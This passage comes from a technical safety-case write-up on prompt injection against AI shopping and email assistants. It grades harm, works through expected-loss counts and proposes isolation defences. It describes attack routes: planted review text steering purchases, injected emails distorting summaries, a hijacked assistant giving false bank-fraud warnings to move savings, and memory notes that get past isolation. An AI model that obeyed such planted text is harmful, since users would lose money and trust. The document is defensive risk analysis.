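Two of the details are useful for agents. Software with several uses gets the highest grade that any one use would receive, which is the same principle as taking the maximum over harms. A serious situation counts as critical if members of the public use the software without professional support, because they are less able to judge the output.

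The 2025 IMDRF document takes a broader view of harm. It suggests counting a "reduction of effectiveness" as well as injury, and gives the example of unwanted bias injected into a decision-making system, whether or not a patient is directly harmed. On this view, a slanted answer is a harm even if the user ignores it. This definition suits a separate claim about slanted answers, but it doesn't help estimate an expected loss, because nobody has lost anything that can be quantified.

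The analogy with agents fails here because the grading depends on the manufacturer's statement of what the software is for, and a hijacked agent doesn't keep to its intended use. A recipe assistant can tell a diabetic user to skip an insulin dose, and an assistant meant only to inform can tell users they must act today. The lower grades also partly assume that users have time to notice a bad recommendation, but an attacker can choose one that is hard to notice. A safety case should therefore grade an agent by the most dangerous use that its output format allows. For free text, that will often mean the top grade.

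The grades also don't measure how much harm is likely. Category III isn't three times as dangerous as category I, so a writer can't add the grades or use them in the expected-loss formula.

D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPTS*, grade agents themselves. Their framework, developed at Meta, has three tiers of safety against prompt injection:

1. The agent detects or prevents injections that could cause direct harm.
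2. It also prevents injections that could cause indirect harm.
3. It guarantees safety under stated assumptions and with a stated level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

The tiers are cumulative. The second tier covers misleading the user, and its example is a search agent that detects instructions in its results that could mislead the user. An agent can therefore reach the first tier and still give users false answers.

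These tiers grade how well an agent resists injections, but an argument that assumes compromise doesn't rely on that resistance. The tiers also don't measure the size of a loss. The division between direct and indirect harm could mislead a reviewer, because the second tier also includes data leaks and a false medical answer can do more damage than many direct harms. The framework is better suited to setting goals for an agent than to limiting what it can do once hijacked.

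### Subtracting harm that would have happened anyway

A designer might object that the user could have read the same web page and been misled without the agent. If so, the agent didn't cause the whole loss, and the safety case should count only the added harm.

Suppose that a page contains planted text promoting a product. The table gives invented figures for the share of users who buy it.

| Who reads the page | Ordinary page | Page with planted text |
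|---|---|---|
| The user | 10% | 12% |
| The assistant, for the user | 10% | 45% |

The planted text raises purchases by 2 percentage points when users read the page themselves and by 35 when the assistant reads it for them. Uptake, which compares the assistant with and without the injection, would be 35 points. The harm added by the agent is 33 points, because this measure also subtracts the text's 2-point effect on users who read the page themselves.

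That last subtraction is often small, because instructions written for an agent may mean nothing to a person or be invisible on the page. It should also reflect what the user would have done without the agent. An agent may read 20 pages before making a recommendation, while a person might open three and never see the planted text.

The added harm also has to include three things that the agent contributes:

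- Authority. A stranger's claim reaches the user in the assistant's own words, without the strange address or clumsy page that might have raised suspicion.
- Personal knowledge. The assistant can connect the attacker's product to private notes that the attacker has never seen, as in the simulations by Wang and colleagues.
- Reach. One planted text can affect everyone whose agent reads it, and each user can receive a different version of the argument.

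The closest human evidence comes from the eBook experiment, in which far more participants chose sponsored books with a persuasive chat assistant than with search results. This isn't a direct test, because the search results did not contain the assistant's arguments.

The objection is stronger for false facts. Fifty fake reviews about battery life could fool a person as easily as an assistant, so much of the resulting loss would have happened anyway. The objection is usually weak for omissions. If an injected email makes the assistant leave out the insurer's payment request, the assistant has added nearly all of the harm, because a user reading the inbox would have seen the request.

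Some agents also protect their users, for instance by ignoring scams that would have fooled the user. This benefit matters when deciding whether to deploy the agent, but it shouldn't reduce the figure for the most harm a hijacked agent can do. IMDRF similarly has regulators characterise a medical device's risk before weighing it against the benefits. If one figure combines harm and benefit, a reader can't tell a harmless agent from one that prevents many small losses and causes a few disastrous ones.

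### Responsibility for the user's choice

A safety case should separate the question of whether the hijacked agent caused the loss from the question of who should bear the blame or the cost. Someone might combine the two by arguing that the harm doesn't count because the user read the recommendation, could have checked it and freely chose to click "Buy".

If the loss wouldn't have happened with an answer the attacker hadn't influenced, the false answer was one of its causes, even though the user's decision was another. The money is lost even if a court holds the user entirely responsible. Whether the attacker, the developer, the shop or the user should pay depends on the law, any contract between them and what each could reasonably have known.

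If a safety case left out every loss that passed through a user's choice, a designer could lower the stated harm by adding a confirmation button, even if users clicked it every time and lost as much as before. The precedents avoid this problem. The aviation limit applies to the error and the missing warning, regardless of whether the pilot should have noticed the error. IMDRF counts harm through a user's decision as indirect harm, which a risk assessment has to include.

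The user's freedom to refuse affects the estimate only by reducing how many users accept the false answer. If half of users would reject it, the expected loss is half what it would be if everyone accepted it. Informed consent can affect how much risk is tolerable. A professional investor who knows that strangers can influence a research assistant may accept more risk than someone who thinks the assistant is an impartial adviser.

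### Matching the rule to the output

One safety case can use different rules for different outputs, as long as it states which rule applies to each.

| Output | Suitable rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A status message that nobody acts on | Exclusion | A false message costs almost nothing |
| Frequent small purchases with known prices and easy returns | Expected loss, for the most harmful choice | The losses are measurable and recoverable |
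| A score or label that triggers an action without review | Worst case | The attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone, and the possible results can be listed |
| Free-text advice on health, savings or legal duties | Separate claim | The worst case has no useful limit, and the uptake evidence is too weak for an average |

The last row is the hardest to support because evidence for the separate claim has to hold even after a hijack. If the model that writes the advice has read the attacker's text, the designer may have no such evidence. The designer can then restrict what the agent can say, keep untrusted text away from it, or state that the safety case does not cover its advice.

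## A worked count for a shopping and email assistant

Suppose 10,000 people use the shopping and email assistant, and each asks it to buy something four times a month. If 1% of those 40,000 purchase tasks involve text from an attacker, there are 400 exposed tasks a month. Suppose also that the attacker hijacks the assistant in all 400.

In the table, "illustrative" marks a value chosen to show the method, which a real safety case would have to replace.

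| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | Illustrative |
| Purchase tasks per user per month | 4 | Illustrative |
| Share of purchase tasks that read attacker text | 1% | Illustrative |
| Highest permitted price per order | €200 | Set by the payment tool |
| Uptake of a steered purchase | 77.4 percentage points | Measured, with simulated users |
| Overpayment per steered purchase | €40 | Illustrative |
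| Uptake of fraudulent advice | 5% | Illustrative |
| Loss per user who follows the advice | €5,000 | Illustrative |
| Exposed purchases close enough to flip (recount only) | 10% | Illustrative |

The 1% rate is meant to represent a case where an attacker posts on the shopping sites that this assistant reads. Scans of the public web suggest a rate about one-sixtieth as high, which would give about six exposed tasks a month.

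### Three totals

The payment tool rejects any order above €200. If it also allows only one order per task, the attacker can spend at most 400 × €200 = €80,000 a month. If we counted only tool actions, the blast radius would be €80,000 a month.

The loss from steered purchases is 400 × 0.774 × €40 = €12,384. The 0.774 is a pessimistic input because it comes from the environment where planted text had the largest effect on simulated users in Wang and colleagues' tests.

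The attacker can also cause harm through the assistant's reply to the user. Suppose the assistant buys the right headphones, then tells the user that their bank has detected fraud and they should move their savings to a "safe" account. If 5% of the 400 users obey and lose €5,000 each, the loss is 400 × 0.05 × €5,000 = €100,000.

| | Per exposed task | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Payment ceiling | €200 | €80,000 |
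| Steered purchases | €31 | €12,384 |
| Fraudulent advice | €250 | €100,000 |

Losses from steered purchases can't exceed the ceiling, because nobody can overpay by more than the price. Fraudulent advice can cause larger losses without breaking any permission bound, because the user sends the money from their own bank account. Lowering the cap on orders to €50 would cut the ceiling to €20,000 but wouldn't change the €100,000 loss from fraudulent advice.

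The product recommender that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe can't buy anything, so its payment ceiling is zero, but an attacker who hijacked it could still make it give the same advice.

### When advice costs more than the ceiling

The two totals are equal when uptake is 4%, which is the cap divided by the loss per victim (€200 / €5,000). The number of exposed tasks multiplies both totals, so it doesn't affect this threshold. With six exposed tasks a month instead of 400, both totals would be much smaller, but the total from advice would still exceed the capped total once uptake passed 4%.

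No experiment has measured how many people would move their savings because an assistant told them to, so the count has to cover a wide range of possible rates. The last column replaces the €5,000 with €2,155, the average value of a fraudulent credit transfer in Europe in 2024.

| Uptake | Victims per month | Loss at €5,000 each | Loss at €2,155 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | €10,000 | €4,310 |
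| 1% | 4 | €20,000 | €8,620 |
| 2% | 8 | €40,000 | €17,240 |
| 4% | 16 | €80,000 | €34,480 |
| 5% | 20 | €100,000 | €43,100 |
| 10% | 40 | €200,000 | €86,200 |
| 25% | 100 | €500,000 | €215,500 |
| 50% | 200 | €1,000,000 | €431,000 |

At the lower loss figure, the harm from advice exceeds the ceiling only when uptake is above about 9.3%, so whether it does at 5% uptake depends on which loss figure is right.

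The €2,155 comes from the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EBA and ECB, the EU's banking regulator and central bank. In 2024, fraudsters who manipulated the payer accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers, so the average mostly reflects the kind of fraud relevant here. But it is an average per transfer, and a victim may make several. It also varies widely between countries. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) gives an average of €5,472 for Cyprus, against €2,102 for the euro area.

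British figures count cases instead of transfers. In 2025, victims who authorised the payment themselves lost £576.4 million in 248,070 cases, or about £2,300 per case, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body. In "malicious redirection", the victim means to pay a real company or person but sends the money to a criminal. This includes criminals who impersonate a bank, as in the example, or change the account number on an invoice. These scams made up 11% of cases and caused £139.3 million in losses, or about £5,100 per case. The other cases, such as fake investments and goods that never arrive, averaged about £2,000.

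The €5,000 figure is therefore reasonable for a false bank warning or account number, but high for a fake shop. The loss used in a safety case should match the kind of advice being modelled.

### Checking the steered purchases

The estimate for steered purchases is less sensitive to its inputs. The table keeps the €40 overpayment and changes only the uptake.

| Basis for uptake | Percentage points | Loss per month |
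|---|---|---|
| Human eBook experiment, hidden persuasion compared with listing sponsored books first | 14 | €2,240 |
| Human eBook experiment, persuasion without instructions to hide it, compared with chance | 41 | €6,560 |
| Simulated users, weakest of three environments | 33.7 | €5,392 |
| Simulated users, strongest environment | 77.4 | €12,384 |
| Strongest environment, most easily persuaded model | 88.2 | €14,112 |
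| Assistant buys without asking, 9.5% clean rate | 90.5 | €14,480 |

The last row applies if the assistant places orders by itself, so the only purchases to subtract are those it would have made anyway.

The €40 is harder to defend. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much extra an AI shopper will pay because of one sentence in a product listing. They showed a model two matched products, added the sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, now an old model, calling headphones a best-seller chosen by over 10,000 customers offset a 12.9% price increase. A recommendation by audio experts offset 19.8%, and "Only a few left in stock" offset 1.6%. The results varied between models, and one small model kept choosing some of the promoted products at more than double the price.

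A premium of 22%, close to the largest measurable for GPT-4o on headphones, comes to about €40 on a €180 pair. But that premium came from ordinary sales claims, which the model could weigh against the price, and a hijacked agent can ignore the price. In *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents over long tasks, text planted in search results and product pages moved shopping agents to options costing two to three times as much. If the agent would otherwise choose an €80 pair, doubling the price adds €80. Tripling it would exceed the cap, so the attacker can add at most €120. At an uptake of 0.774, a €120 overpayment would cost users €37,152 a month, three times the original estimate but still well below the ceiling.

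Some of that extra money may buy a better product, so the price difference may overstate the loss. A safety case could use €40 as an estimate of the average loss if there is evidence for it, but not as a limit on the loss.

### The recount with isolated reviews

Now suppose the designer rebuilds the purchase tasks with isolated review scoring and allows no free text from untrusted sources in the reply. The attacker can then only return false scores.

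With five false scores and at least 50 reviews per product, a rival product can win only if its honest average is within 0.4 points of the best. If this is true for 10% of exposed purchases and every user accepts the result, the loss is 40 purchases × €40 = €1,600 a month.

The recount assumes that every user accepts the steered purchase, so comparing its result with the original €12,384 would slightly understate the new design's benefit. If every user had accepted it in the first count too, the loss would have been €16,000, so isolation cuts the loss by 90%.

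The designer can measure the 10% by running the scoring code on real requests and counting how often a rival product comes within 0.4 points of the winner. But an attacker will choose products that are already close to winning, so the share could be much higher among exposed purchases than among all purchases. If half of the exposed purchases could flip, the loss would be €8,000, and if all of them could, it would return to €16,000.

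Products with similar review scores can have different prices, so a flip could still cost more than €40. When the prices of the close products differ by more than that, the code could show the user their names and prices and let the user choose.

The loss from fraudulent advice in purchase tasks falls from €100,000 to zero, provided the attacker can't write any part of the reply, including product names, which are easy to overlook. A seller who can name a product "Call this number to confirm your order" can put free text on the user's screen, so the names should come from catalogue entries that sellers can't edit.

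### What users give up

The restricted assistant loses any detail in the reviews that the scores don't capture. It can't use the seller's description or explain a choice in its own words. Because it needs 50 reviews, it also can't recommend new or unusual products.

The shopping test by Jacob and colleagues is weak evidence about this loss, because its requests rarely depended on reviews. A designer should measure the loss on requests that do, such as "decent headphones for the train".

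A small loss of usefulness would outweigh the new design's benefit. The design prevents €10,784 in steered purchases and €100,000 in fraudulent advice, a total of €110,784, or about €2.77 for each of the 40,000 purchase tasks. By this count, users would be better off with the original design if the restricted assistant's choices were worth €3 less to them on average. At the exposure rate from the web scans, the break-even point is only about 4 cents per purchase. A low exposure rate therefore weakens the case for restrictions, although an average doesn't show how badly a single victim could be hurt.

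### Email summaries that still have no limit

The 400 exposed tasks are all purchases. Requests about email need a separate count, but there is no measured exposure rate for them.

A list of amounts and deadlines still has a limit if a separate call reads each email. Three common requests don't fit that design:

- A free-text summary of an email from a stranger. Even if the call reads nothing else, the attacker can write the whole summary, including a false bank warning.
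- A summary of a conversation that includes a stranger's message. This covers emails that a colleague has forwarded, where the sender's address looks trustworthy but the text may not be.
- An overview of the whole inbox written by one call. One injected email can then change what the assistant says about all the others, including the insurer's payment request.

The loss from these answers has no useful upper limit, but a safety case can still describe what might happen. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that stay close to the user's original task, requires that in a harmful test case, somebody who acts normally on the altered answer ends up materially worse off, for example by losing money or granting access they shouldn't. Under this rule, the entry for the insurer's email would read "the user misses Friday's payment and loses cover", rather than "the summary is inaccurate".

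### The claim in safety-case form

The recount supports a claim like this:

In a month with at most 400 exposed purchase tasks, text planted in reviews causes users to overpay by no more than €1,600 in expectation, even if the attacker controls every model call that reads that text. This figure excludes email summaries, losses to people other than users, and harm from unsuitable products.

The claim holds only if the following conditions do.

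| Condition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| At most 400 purchase tasks a month read attacker text | Regular scans of the pages the assistant reads, with an allowance for injections the scans miss |
| The payment tool allows one order per task, up to €200 | Tests that submit forbidden orders |
| Each review has its own call, and the code accepts only scores from 1 to 5 and weights them equally | Tests that replace a call's output with the worst values an attacker could send |
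| The attacker can place at most five false scores, and each product has at least 50 reviews | The shop's data on fake accounts and verified purchases |
| At most 10% of exposed purchases have a rival within 0.4 points | Clean runs on the kinds of product that attackers target |
| No automatic choice costs over €40 more than a close rival | Tests of the code that hands these choices to the user |
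| The model that plans purchases never reads reviews, seller descriptions, emails or notes saved from them | Inspection of everything that enters its context |
| Replies contain only fixed sentences and catalogue data that sellers can't edit | Tests that put hostile text in every field a seller controls |

The condition on the planning model is easy to break in an assistant that also handles email. If a stranger's message can add a note to the assistant's memory, and the planning model later reads that note while shopping, the attacker has bypassed the review scoring. The limit on harm through the payment tool would then return to €80,000, and there would be no limit on harm through replies that the planning model can write freely.

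The remaining gap is mainly the email summaries. Unless the designer removes them or finds separate evidence for them, whoever approves the assistant needs to know that it has an unassessed risk.

### Faults a reviewer can find in the text

A reviewer can find some of the most serious mistakes in a count like this without running any tests.

A writer can count user confirmation twice by taking uptake from an experiment in which people could refuse, then subtracting a further share for users who notice the manipulation. In the eBook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 22.3% of participants who talked to the openly persuasive assistant reported noticing any bias. A writer might start with the 41-point uptake, which gives a loss of €6,560, and reduce it by 22.3% to about €5,100. But the 41 points already exclude anyone who noticed and chose another book. A reviewer can catch this error by looking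 for a second discount labelled "user vigilance" or "confirmation step" and checking whether the first figure already includes it.

**Averages used against an adaptive attacker.** It is a mistake to assume compromise and then multiply by a benchmark's average attack success rate. Multiplying the €100,000 by the success rates that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found would give less than €1,000 for fixed attacks and €96,700 for adaptive ones, but neither rate belongs in an estimate that already assumes compromise. Averaging over several kinds of false answer is the same mistake, because the attacker would choose the most harmful one.

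The text cites an uptake percentage from another domain without saying what the participants did or what they could lose. Google DeepMind's figures for committing money are about 10 percentage points for investments and 1 for health products. The first would put the loss from fraudulent advice at €200,000 and the second at €20,000, so only the first exceeds the €80,000 ceiling. Neither experiment involved moving savings after a bank warning. The reviewer should ask for the original decision and stakes next to every uptake figure, and for a range if they don't match the case being assessed.

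The text leaves out losses to third parties because it gives every loss "per user" or subtracts refunds without saying who paid them. Seers, reporting for Reuters, writes that British banks must reimburse victims of authorised payment fraud up to £85,000, and that they returned £354.3 million in 2025. That is about 61% of what victims lost. Subtracting refunds at the same rate would cut the €100,000 to about €39,000 and bring it below the ceiling, even though the banks would have lost the difference. Across Europe, the EBA and ECB found that users bore around 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, so the same discount would overstate refunds there.

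Honest sellers lose money too. If each of the roughly 310 steered purchases a month in the first count replaced an €80 sale by a competitor, competitors would lose about €24,800 in revenue a month, twice what the users overpaid. A safety case that relies on task completion rates can miss this harm. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark that sorts attacks on web agents by who suffers the harm, scores buying the product named in an injected review as a successful attack, but not by itself as a failure to complete the user's task.
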